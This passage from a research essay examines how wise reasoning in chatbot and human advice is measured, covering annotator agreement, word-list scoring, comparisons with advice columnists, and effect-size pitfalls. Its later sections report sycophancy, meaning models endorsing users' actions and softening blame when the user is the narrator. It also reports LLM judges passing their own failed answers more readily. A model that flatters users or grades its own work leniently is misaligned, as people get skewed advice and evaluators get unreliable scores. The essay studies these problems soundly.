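That is no reason to relax. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a case study of how texts express evaluations, found agreement too low to rely on either kind of annotator for training a classifier, and recommends checking models afresh for each new task. One of its main problems was the line between explicit and implicit meaning, which matters for humility as well. "I don't know his side" is explicit, but a speaker can also show humility by asking a good question. (The human annotators in that study were not native speakers of English, which may have lowered agreement.)

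GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are old models, and a current one might do better on all these texts. But better results on Reddit comments would still only show how well it scores text written by people.

### From human stories to model answers

A model's answer to a "Dear Abby" letter differs from a workplace narrative in ways that could affect how a coder scores it. The narrative's writer describes a quarrel they took part in, often untidily. The model advises a stranger in neat paragraphs and may use nearly the same sentence about uncertainty in every reply.

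A made-up example shows how this could distort a comparison. Suppose that half of the human answers and half of a chatbot's answers show humility. People express it in many different ways, and the coder detects it in only 60% of those human answers, roughly GPT-4.1's rate on political posts. The chatbot always expresses it with something like "I'm only hearing one side of this", which the coder detects 95% of the time. If the coder has no false positives, it will report humility in 30% of the human answers and 47.5% of the chatbot's, even though the true rates are equal.

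The error could also go the other way. If a coder doesn't count a sentence the chatbot often repeats, it will probably reject that sentence each time it appears, and collecting more replies won't correct the error. D'Alonzo and colleagues could argue that some of their classifier's mistakes cancelled out in averages, because it mislabelled humble and arrogant posts as neutral about equally often. There is less reason to expect mistakes to cancel out when the text is uniform.

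No published study appears to have compared model and human coders on model-written answers to these dilemmas. Such a study would not take a huge effort. Trained coders could score a few hundred replies from several chatbots without knowing who wrote them. The researchers could then calculate kappa separately for people's answers and for each chatbot's.

### Coders that favour their own text

A model used as a coder may favour answers written by itself or by a closely related model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as both authors and judges. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on one criterion at a time, much as a present-or-absent coder does. The researchers counted how often each judge wrongly passed answers that failed a criterion, then divided its error rate for its own answers by its error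 rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism, even if the judge is equally lenient with every model.

A computer program could check some of the criteria, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. Even on these criteria, most judges passed their own failing answers more readily. GPT-5 had the highest ratio on the coding problems, about 20, even though its verdicts there were the most accurate overall (97% correct).

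The closest match to wise reasoning is HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, including some about tone. Six of the 12 judges were more lenient with their own answers, four were stricter, and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5 was 54% more likely to pass its own failed answers than those of unrelated models, while Llama 4 Maverick, the strictest with itself, was 29% less likely. The bias moved HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy, and humility and perspective-taking are much closer to communication.

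HealthBench has no answer key for such criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models as the correct verdict. They believe this made the bias look smaller than it was, because the vote included models from the judges' own families. It also means the study can't show how much any judge differed from human opinion.

Other researchers think much of the reported favouritism is an illusion. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a strong model may give its own answers high scores because they are good, and that only a comparison with trusted judgments can separate quality from bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that the mistakes judges make when they are unsure can look like favouritism. In its replications of four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results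 lost statistical significance.

Some of the bias is probably real despite this criticism. Pombal and colleagues counted only verdicts that went against the reference, compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on other models' answers, and report that the effect on checkable criteria persists after they allow for difficulty. But the older estimates are likely too high, and the HealthBench results show that researchers can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a standard amount.

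Choosing a coder from a different company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, taking a majority vote among several coders reduced the bias but did not remove it. Neither step guarantees that the scores match human judgment. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback in education, human evaluators preferred one teaching assistant's feedback to another's, but a model ranked the two in the opposite order. People had written both sets of feedback, so self-preference could not explain the reversal. Finding out what a particular coder gets wrong still requires people to score a sample of model answers.

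### Scoring by word lists

An older method scores text without a language model, by having a computer count words and phrases from a list. It gives the same text the same score every time and can show which words produced the score. Such simple methods also require less technical skill than training a custom classifier, though *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* suggests that language models may now lower that skill barrier.

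Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee (2025), in *Modeling Wise Decision Making*, made lists of phrases to score 100 people in India, aged 10 to 39, on five components of wisdom. The participants looked at 13 drawings of stick figures in moral dilemmas, such as finding a wallet or seeing children bully another child, and said aloud what they would do and why. The list for intellectual humility includes "I might be wrong", "I don't know" and "it depends". The score for each component is the number of matching words divided by the total number of words.

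The system then uses fuzzy logic, which lets a score be partly "low" and partly "moderate", whereas an ordinary cut-off would assign it to only one category. It combines the components using 21 rules, one of which gives a high wisdom rating when humility, perspective-taking and reflectiveness are all high.

The system rated 90 participants low, 10 moderate and none high. Kaman and colleagues attribute this to their young sample and deliberately strict rules, but the scoring formula may also contribute. Read literally, the published thresholds rate an answer "low" in humility unless more than a quarter of its words belong to listed phrases, and "high" only if more than two-thirds do. A thoughtful 100-word answer that includes "I might be wrong" once would score .04, while an answer that says only "I don't know" would score 1, the maximum.

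Two invented replies to the bedtime letter show the problem:

- "It depends. I don't know, I might be wrong, but he's a bully and she should leave."
- "We have one letter from one spouse. His account of these evenings is missing, and it could change everything."

Nine of the 17 words in the first reply match the humility list, so it scores .53, which counts as moderate. The second reply scores 0, although it identifies what GPT-4's real reply overlooked. A human coder might also give the first reply some credit for its "I don't know", but would be unlikely to give the second reply none.

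Phrase matching also ignores how a speaker uses the words. "I don't know why she puts up with him" earns points for humility. "Call the police" is on the list of phrases for concern for others, so "I'd never call the police" would also count.

The scores correlated with two established wisdom questionnaires and a measure of perspective-taking, but only at .20 to .22, which Kaman and colleagues describe as limited overlap. The strongest correlation they report is with extraversion (−.31), a trait they had included because wisdom scores should not be related to it. Perhaps quieter people hedge more, or give shorter answers in which each hedge counts for more.

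Answer length would complicate any comparison between chatbots and people. Human coders tend to give longer answers higher scores, whereas this formula gives each marker less weight in a longer answer. The same five-paragraph chatbot answer could therefore score higher than people's answers with human coders and lower with the formula.

A language model can in principle read the two bedtime replies for their meaning, which is the main argument for using one as a coder. Researchers could easily check whether it does so by writing a few dozen such pairs, with stock phrases in one reply and the substance in the other, and seeing which reply the model marks as humble.

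## Comparing model answers with human answers

Comparing how wisely chatbots and people reason requires answers from both, scored in the same way. The 2024 test scored only the chatbots' replies. Other studies have compared model and human answers to the same social or moral problems, but they asked readers which answer they preferred or checked the answers against a key. None of them coded the answers for humility, perspective-taking or the other wise-reasoning criteria, so they provide only indirect evidence, and the earlier ones tested models that have since been replaced. The studies are most useful for showing what can distort a comparison between models and people.

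### GPT-4 against newspaper columnists

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, used material much like Grossmann's. They picked five letters at random from each of ten advice columns, including "Dear Abby", and asked GPT-4 to answer each one. Then 404 crowd workers each read one letter with two unlabelled replies, GPT-4's and the columnist's, and said which was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall.

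GPT-4 won on all five questions. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers put its share of the votes at about three-quarters. Readers did no better than chance at guessing which reply came from the computer (54% were correct), yet 77% said they would rather have a human answer a letter of their own.

GPT-4's replies also averaged 281 words, about twice the columnists' 142. So Howe and colleagues repeated the survey with 401 new people, this time telling GPT-4 to keep each reply shorter than the columnist's reply to the same letter. Its replies now averaged 143 words, and they again won on all five questions. Length therefore can't fully explain the first result, though it may have added to GPT-4's lead.

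One letter came from a marine biologist who studied dolphins in California. She had fallen in love with a man who was moving to the Rocky Mountains, and she didn't want a long-distance relationship. GPT-4 sympathized, suggested that the couple might find a coastal town near mountains, and said that whatever they chose should feel right for both of them. The columnist asked her what the hell she was talking about, accused her of ignoring her boyfriend's happiness, and told her to try six months apart.

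Most readers would understandably call the first reply more empathetic and balanced, but a wise-reasoning coder might see less difference between them. GPT-4 would earn points for the compromise, but only the columnist asks what the boyfriend wants. In the parts the article prints, neither reply mentions that it is based on little knowledge of the couple.

Newspaper columnists also write to entertain thousands of readers, and a rude joke that works in print may look like bad advice in a survey. GPT-4's win shows that survey participants preferred its replies to published columns, but it does not show that GPT-4 gives better advice than a columnist would give in private.

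### GPT-4 and GPT-4o against The Ethicist

*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". It used 20 dilemmas published in the column between May and August 2023, including one from a man who had hidden a trust fund from his spouse throughout their marriage. That version of GPT-4 was trained on text up to September 2021, so its training data couldn't have included the letters or Appiah's answers.

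To remove differences in style, Terwiesch and Meincke also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's other replies as an example and revised their instructions until its answers matched his in length and paragraphing. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343. The raters were 100 people from an online platform, a class of business students, and a panel of academics and clergy.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), the final version of the research, reports that GPT-4's and Appiah's answers tied on usefulness. When raters saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 7, GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data ruled out an advantage for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point. When raters saw both answers and had to choose one, they chose GPT-4's 57%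 of the time. That preference came mostly from the online group, who chose GPT-4's answer 60% of the time. The business students split almost evenly, and the experts chose GPT-4's answer in 61 of 110 cases, a margin that could be due to chance.

In a second experiment with 642 people, the blinded preference for the AI's advice was smaller, at 53.7%. Preferences also varied by dilemma, and Meincke and colleagues found four for which people became less likely to choose the AI after reading its advice. These tended to be less emotional problems, such as whether to move beach gear left to reserve a spot. For these, Appiah had said what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

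Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a stronger result for a newer model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and Appiah on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Nuance is arguably the closest of these ratings to what wise-reasoning coders look for, so GPT-4o's lead may have been smallest on the most relevant one. But a nuance rating is still an overall impression, and a reader can call an answer nuanced without checking whether it considers the other person's side.

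Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the dilemmas date from the period covered by GPT-4o's training text. This weakens the study, because Appiah's answers to those dilemmas may have been in that text.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the whole approach. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argues that a crowd worker who reads quickly may reject an answer Appiah has thought about at length, and that the crowd's average is no more reliable than Appiah's judgment. The expert panel's results partly address his objection, since the experts also rated the two sources about equally useful. But only 17 experts took part, and six of them gave the separate ratings.

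Terwiesch and Meincke raise two further problems with ratings. First, averaging penalizes advice that divides readers. An answer that half the readers score 7 and the other half score 1 does worse than a bland answer that everybody scores 5, even though the divisive answer might change someone's mind. Second, GPT-4 had been through preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that human or automated judges rate higher. It had therefore trained for something close to a contest decided by raters, while Appiah had not.

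### A social test with an answer key

Scoring answers against a key keeps readers' preferences from affecting the results. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) does this with a situational judgment test, a type of test employers use to select staff. It describes 12 difficult social situations and offers four possible actions for each. The test-taker picks the best and worst actions, gaining a point for each match with the key and losing one for picking the key's worst action as best or its best as worst, so scores run from −24 to 24. The key came from 109 experts and was unpublished, so the chatbots couldn't have learned it.

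Five chatbots took the test ten times each. The human scores came from 276 people applying to become pilots, a group that does better than the general public on such tests and had good reason to try hard.

| Test-taker | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | 0.66 |
| Copilot | 17.5 | 1.36 |
| You.com | 16.8 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 | 0.81 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 | 3.27 |
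| Gemini | 13.9 | 1.14 |

The top three did significantly better than the applicants, and the other two did about as well. This is good evidence that chatbots could already recognize socially skilful behaviour in 2024, at least as Western experts define it. But picking the best of four options is easier than coming up with one, and a multiple-choice test doesn't let test-takers say that they have heard only part of the story.

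Mittelstädt and colleagues also asked the chatbots to rate every option, and the ratings correlated strongly with the experts' (.78 to .87). Two sets of ratings can correlate strongly and still differ in level, because correlation only measures whether they rise and fall together. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes such a case. Two older OpenAI models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral acts. The predictions correlated highly with the real ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did.

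### Newer models and human advisers

Two studies from late 2026 tested more recent models. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 22 mental health clinicians and trainees about conversations in which a chatbot was losing its user's trust, which therapists call a rupture. In one of the 21 scenarios, the user firmly rejects the chatbot's suggestion to break assignments into smaller steps. The participants named the type of rupture, said what they would do next, and then rated replies by ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.

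The models did better than the clinicians at naming ruptures. All three models put every scenario in the right broad category, while the clinicians did so 73% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. One clinician said a user's short answers might be a sign of withdrawal or just how that user normally talks, and that there wasn't enough context to know. A wise-reasoning coder would give points for that remark, but it earns none when responses are scored against an answer key. The scenarios were also adapted from the manual that defines the categories, and clinicians who knew this system well agreed with the key more often.

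The models' replies averaged 2.99 out of 5 for effectiveness. Several clinicians said the replies were better than they had expected and made a reasonable first move. Lee and colleagues summarize the main complaint as being that the replies had the "right ingredients" but delivered them too quickly, too generally or with too little feeling for the user's position. The replies acknowledged the user's feelings and then went straight to solutions. They also told users how they felt without asking. One clinician compared the replies to a flow chart and another to a textbook, although a few found particular replies quite human.

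Wise-reasoning scores mostly reflect whether an answer contains certain elements, such as perspective-taking. A sentence such as "I can hear how painful this is for you" could earn points for perspective-taking even if the user is bored and not in pain. The clinicians noticed when a guess about feelings seemed wrong or badly timed, but the criteria don't directly measure accuracy or timing.

But the study doesn't show that clinicians would have written better replies. Nobody rated the clinicians' own suggestions, so there is no human score to compare with 2.99. The clinicians also knew they were rating a chatbot, and eight of the 22 had a negative view of AI in counselling. They could describe several steps in their suggestions, whereas each model had to choose one strategy from a list of ten and write a single reply.

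In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants had to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with GPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a discussion. The researchers truthfully told those who had a chat whether their adviser was an AI or a person.

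People rated GPT-5.5 as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations on each. Despite the higher ratings, average donations did not differ significantly between those who talked to GPT-5.5 (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who received no advice (£30.40). A donation has no right answer, so these amounts can't show whether the advice was good.

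### Choosing the people

The choice of people to compare a chatbot with depends on the question. A comparison with average adults can show whether a chatbot's answer is wiser than what someone might hear from a friend. Older adults would be a harder test on conflicts between groups, since they scored higher on these in Michigan. Researchers would need to compare a chatbot with counsellors to find out whether it could stand in for one. The only raw averages for wise reasoning come from people with postgraduate education, so researchers would have to collect new answers from any of these groups.

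Some comparisons use a much narrower human standard. In *SI-Bench* (2025), a test of social intelligence, the human baseline was a single graduate student with a background in psychology. The best models beat the student by 1.82 to 2.60 points on explaining people's motives, emotional attitudes and the causes of their behaviour. With only one person, we can't tell whether the models beat people in general or just somebody who wrote short explanations.

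*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four small models with the most popular comments on 11,565 Reddit posts about relationships. On a measure of how strongly advice leaned towards leaving the partner, the comments scored .58 and the models between .20 and .40. The models also hedged more and asked the poster to consider the partner's side far more often. All of this would probably raise the models' scores on a wise-reasoning scale. But van Nuenen chose the forum because its users vote for blunt, confident answers, and expects advice from friends or family to be less extreme.

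The models were cautious even when at least 70% of a post's commenters favoured leaving the relationship, often because of abuse or infidelity. If wisdom were scored by counting hedges, the models would score higher than the commenters on those posts too, though the commenters may well have been right.

The people also need a reason to try. The human advisers in Maier and colleagues' study wrote only 64.5 words per conversation to a stranger they would never meet. Their answers fairly represent what paid strangers write online, but the same people would probably put more effort into advising a friend in trouble.

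### Giving both sides the same task

People and models should get the same letter and the same questions, in the same order. Small changes in wording affect a model's answers, which complicates the comparison. When van Nuenen asked the models to respond as commenters on the forum would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in advice to leave by 38%. A researcher could therefore make a model seem more or less humble by telling it whom to imitate.

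The form of the conversation also affects a model's answers. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In live chats with people who had their own views, it suggested an average of £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Scores on single replies to letters may therefore be a poor guide to how a model reasons with a user over several messages.

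Another problem is that the Michigan participants answered aloud, while models answer in writing. A speaker can't delete a careless remark, but may also say "I don't know" while thinking, which earns points. Written answers usually leave out both. The simplest solution is to have people write their answers to the same letter, with time to revise. Live typing isn't equivalent, since in Maier and colleagues' chats the human advisers produced about 12 words a minute and GPT-5.5 about 130.

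### Matching length without changing the answer

Longer answers scored higher in the Michigan interviews, so a comparison that ignores length will tend to favour whichever side gives longer answers. Differences in length can also distort comparisons between models. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment in which people talked to one of three chatbots, Claude's typical first reply was 191 words, ChatGPT's was 151 and Gemini's was 87.

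Researchers can correct for length statistically, as Grossmann and colleagues did before comparing countries, but only if the human and model answers overlap in length. In Maier and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 wrote 525 words per conversation, nearly 11 standard deviations above the human average, so no human adviser is likely to have written close to that much. To correct for length, researchers would have to guess how people would score if they wrote eight times as much.

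Howe and colleagues' word limit avoids this guess, but it changes the task. A model that has to cut its reply in half might drop the sentence about the husband's feelings and keep the advice, or do the reverse. People could instead write to a minimum length, though some would then pad their answers. Reporting scores both with and without a limit may be best. Scores with a limit would show how well models and people use the same space, and scores without one would show what users get.

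### Hiding who wrote what

Knowing the source changes people's judgments. In Meincke and colleagues' second experiment, 53.7% of choices favoured GPT-4's advice when the source was hidden and 46.8% when it was shown, though the text was identical. Knowing the source could also change coders' scores for humility.

Readers can sometimes tell which answers a model wrote even when the names are removed. Howe and colleagues' readers couldn't identify the chatbot. But in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and university students explained why various acts were right or wrong, and people could often tell which explanations were GPT-4's. The same people had rated GPT-4's explanations higher before they knew that a computer had written any. A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority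 of LLMs*, argues that GPT-4's writing style accounts for the higher ratings.

Coders who read hundreds of replies will recognize a chatbot's habits faster than someone who reads one pair. To make the replies harder to tell apart, researchers could remove headings and bullet points and correct people's spelling. They could also ask the coders to guess the author of each reply after scoring it, since blinding has failed if the coders usually guess correctly.

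Terwiesch and Meincke made the source of the answers harder to spot by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah. But the test then measures how well GPT-4 can write like a philosopher rather than how it normally answers. GPT-4 might also copy Appiah's way of weighing a problem. A wise-reasoning test could reduce this risk by using an example reply on a neutral subject, such as choosing a holiday.

### Using problems the model hasn't seen

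A model may have read an old advice letter, the columnist's reply and readers' comments on both during training. The letters Howe and colleagues used went back to November 2019, so some probably predate GPT-4's training cutoff. The risk is greater for the wise-reasoning test, because Grossmann's manual prints the bedtime letter with high-scoring answers. A model trained on the manual could reproduce the markers that score well without reasoning through the problem.

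Letters published after a model's training are safer to use, as long as the model can't search the web. Letters written for the study are safer still, because researchers can keep them private and so reuse them with later models. The researchers would need to test these letters on people first, since an invented quarrel may be simpler than a real one.

None of the studies with full details available meets all of these conditions.

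| Study | Human answers | Similar length | Source hidden | Problems new to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Columnists' published replies | In the second survey | Yes | Some |
| Meincke and colleagues | Appiah's published replies | Yes | Yes, except in one condition | Yes |
| Mittelstädt and colleagues | Pilot applicants' choices | Not relevant to multiple choice | Not needed, as a key set the scores | Key unpublished |
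| Lee and colleagues | Clinicians' spoken suggestions, unrated | No | No | Adapted from a manual |
| Maier and colleagues | Participants' live typed advice | No | No | New task |

Meincke and colleagues come closest, but their human side is one man.

### Why ten runs are not ten people

Researchers often run a model repeatedly and average the results. These runs all come from the same trained model and differ mainly because of chance in how it picks words, so 100 runs are not equivalent to 100 people, who have had different parents, jobs and marriages.

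On the situational judgment test, Claude's answers varied less from run to run than the pilot applicants' answers varied from person to person. In each run, Claude chose the best and worst actions for 12 situations, making 24 choices. On 19 of these, it was right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. Among the applicants, the share who chose correctly ranged from 26% to 88%. In the first situation, 64% of them identified the best action, but Claude missed it every time. In the ninth, 59% of them identified the best action, but none of the five chatbots did in any of their 50 runs.

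A model's mistakes can therefore repeat in a way that people's don't. If a chatbot fails to consider the husband's view of bedtime once, it may do so in most of its replies to that letter, and more runs will only measure the same omission more precisely. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found a similar uniformity in wording. On a scale where 1 means the same content, replies from one chatbot to different people had an average similarity of .88 to .90, compared with .49 to .56 for the people's own messages. (The people were asking for advice and the chatbot was giving it, so part of the gap may come from the kind of text.)

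Adding letters reduces the margin of error much more than adding runs. Suppose a model's typical score varies between letters with a standard deviation of 0.4, and its scores on the same letter vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten letters and ten runs of each, the margin of error (one standard error) for its average over all such letters is about 0.13. Raising the number of runs to 100 per letter leaves it at about 0.13. Using forty letters with one run each lowers it to about 0.07 and takes 40 replies instead of 1,000.

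A sample of 1,000 replies from one model is evidence about that one model. For a claim about chatbots in general, the sample size is the number of models, and even the models aren't fully independent of each other. In Mittelstädt and colleagues' test, Copilot's ratings of the options correlated at .98 with ChatGPT's.

### One gap, several effect sizes

The small spread between a model's runs also affects how large a difference looks. Researchers often report a gap as an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. When they compare people with a model, the effect size depends heavily on whose standard deviation they use.

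Suppose that 100 people answer the same set of letters and average 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A model answers the whole set 100 times and averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.) The gap is 0.3 points. Divided by the human standard deviation, it is

0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

If human scores follow a normal distribution, the model's average score is at about the 69th percentile, higher than about 69% of people's scores. A percentile is easy to interpret because it shows where the model ranks among actual people.

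The usual formula for two groups instead combines both spreads into a pooled standard deviation. With equal numbers of people and runs, that is

√((0.6² + 0.2²) / 2) = 0.45

and the effect size becomes 0.3 / 0.45, or about 0.67. A reader who turned this into a percentile would place the model at the 75th, although nobody's score has changed. The model's consistency has made its lead look bigger.

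The pooled figure also depends on how often the researcher runs the model, because the formula gives more weight to the larger group.

| Runs of the model, against 100 people | Pooled standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 1.14 |

A researcher could more than double the effect size by leaving a computer on overnight. The human standard deviation doesn't have this problem.

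An average can also obscure where in the range of scores the model and people differ. In this example, about 43% of people score below 1.1 and about 12% score above 1.9, but almost none of the model's runs fall in either range. The model would be a safer choice than a random stranger but a worse one than the wisest person in a group of ten. Even this comparison is unreliable if the model's scores are bunched together because they are close to the top of the scale, since the scale can't then register better answers.

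Real studies show the same effect. Claude's lead over the pilot applicants was 1.6 human standard deviations, but it would be 2.2 if the two spreads counted equally. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026), seven models from five companies and 35 Polish physicians and psychologists rated their own intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the experts averaged 29.0 with a standard deviation of 8.1, a gap of 1.5 human standard deviations, or 2.1 with both spreads counted equally. These self-ratings don't measure how humble a coder would have found either group's answers.

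## Perspective-taking when the user is part of the conflict

Wise-reasoning tests use strangers' problems, but someone who asks a chatbot about an argument with their sister is part of the conflict and may hope to hear that they were right. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, could affect perspective-taking in particular, because the simplest way to take the user's side is to ignore the other person's. The evidence is indirect, since no published study appears to have applied the wise-reasoning coding scheme to replies about users' own conflicts. However, one large study of sycophancy also counted how often replies considered the other person.

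### How often models take the user's side

That study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. Its first author is Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and a different team did the study of awe and wise reasoning. Cheng's team tested 11 models, listed in an earlier version of the paper (2025) as GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven downloadable models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen.

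The models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also judged 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For these posts, the models gave only a verdict. For the other messages, GPT-4o read each reply and labelled whether it endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The main measure was

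endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + non-endorsing replies)

The formula covers only explicit stances. It excludes neutral replies and implicit endorsements of an action because human annotators often disagreed about which was which.

In the headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did (48% in the body of the article). Despite the wording, this is probably a gap in percentage points, because a chart caption describes it as the difference from a human baseline of 39%. The models would then have endorsed the user in about 87% of the replies that counted, compared with about 58% if the figure is a relative increase.

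The typical model took an explicit stance on 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so its endorsement rate is based on about 29% of its replies. When the researchers instead calculated explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, nine of the eleven models still endorsed users more often than people did, while two small models did so less often.

The human baseline is also unusual. All but 39 of the human answers came from Reddit, generally the most popular comments, and Reddit users may be blunter than a friend. The other 39 were columnists' replies from Howe and colleagues' study.

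Cheng and colleagues selected r/AmITheAsshole posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with these writers 51% of the time. The human figure was 0% because of how the posts were selected, and random answers would have scored 50%. The result still matters for users, since about half of these people would have been told that they had done nothing wrong. But Cheng's summary in a Stanford University report (2026) that, by default, "AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong" is too strong, because the models would have told the other half that they were.

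### What affirmation does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from r/AmITheAsshole and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and unacceptable.

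On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how the affirmed group's average differed from the criticized group's.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
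| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected these two outcomes. Of the participants who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Participants still rated the affirming replies as better.

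The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from affirmation making them less so. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do about the relationship, not whether they did it. Still, the results suggest that leaving out the other person's side can matter outside the chat.

### How often replies considered the other person

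In the live chats, the affirming version of GPT-4o considered another person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. The critical version did so "much more frequently", according to the 2025 version of the paper, which charts the rate without giving a number.

A reply counted only if it explained why someone else might feel or think differently about the situation. Just mentioning another person, for example "your sister", was not enough. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and two experts who checked 100 of them agreed with its labels 85% and 94% of the time. The definition is similar to that of perspective-taking in Grossmann's coding scheme, so this measure is the closest thing to a wise-reasoning score for advice about people's real conflicts.

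Both versions were the same model with different instructions, so the affirming version was clearly able to consider the other person. But neither was an ordinary chatbot. The critical version was instructed to find the user at fault, and pointing to the other person's feelings is an obvious way to do that. A sentence like "Your sister probably felt humiliated" earns points for perspective-taking even if the model would have blamed the user whatever the story was.

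Ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 also wrote the next reply in these conversations, and they endorsed users about as often as the affirming version did. They may therefore have left out the other person most of the time too, but the published counts cover only the two instructed versions.

### The same story, with and without the user in it

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) directly measured how models respond differently when the user is part of the conflict. They gave seven models the same 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole twice, once as somebody else's story and once as the user's own. In the first version, they asked the model to comment on "the narrator's actions". In the second, they sent the post as an ordinary message from the user.

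In one example, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury to convict. When a model evaluated the juror as the narrator, it called the juror's conduct highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the juror was the user, the model wrote that the experience must have been surprising and intense, and that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

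Every model became more lenient towards the user. The counts below follow from the percentages Li and colleagues report for three of them.

| Model | Blamed the narrator | Dropped the blame for the user | Blamed only the user | Blamed the user, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 | 52 | 0 | 136 |
| GPT-5 | 143 | 58 | 2 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 175 | 81 | 1 | 95 |

Llama blamed the narrator in 32 more posts than GPT-5 did when the narrator was a stranger, but in only 8 more when the narrator was the user. Tests about strangers' conflicts can therefore exaggerate both the differences between models and how critical each one is.

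Some of the drop may come from the prompts. Only the first version explicitly asked for an evaluation, so a model might not have given an opinion on the second because it wasn't asked for one. Mentioning the user's mood also made most of the models more lenient. The moods tested included sadness, loneliness and distress. On these posts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy rose by 17 to 25 percentage points when it had information about how the user had been feeling.

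Li and colleagues coded whether a reply blamed the user, which is different from whether it considered the other person. A reply can do either without the other. For example, it can explain how the defendant must feel without condemning the juror. But if models hold back criticism when the user is involved, they may also hold back the other side's reasons, since those often imply criticism of the user. A good perspective-taking score on letters about strangers is therefore probably a best case for how well the model considers the other side when users ask about their own quarrels.

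Grossmann's questions seem to have presented the wife in the bedtime letter as a third party, so flattery would not explain GPT-4's score of 0 for perspective-taking. A model can overlook the other person's perspective even when the user is not part of the conflict. When the user is part of it, the model can both flatter the user and overlook the other person.

### Why this is not Solomon's paradox

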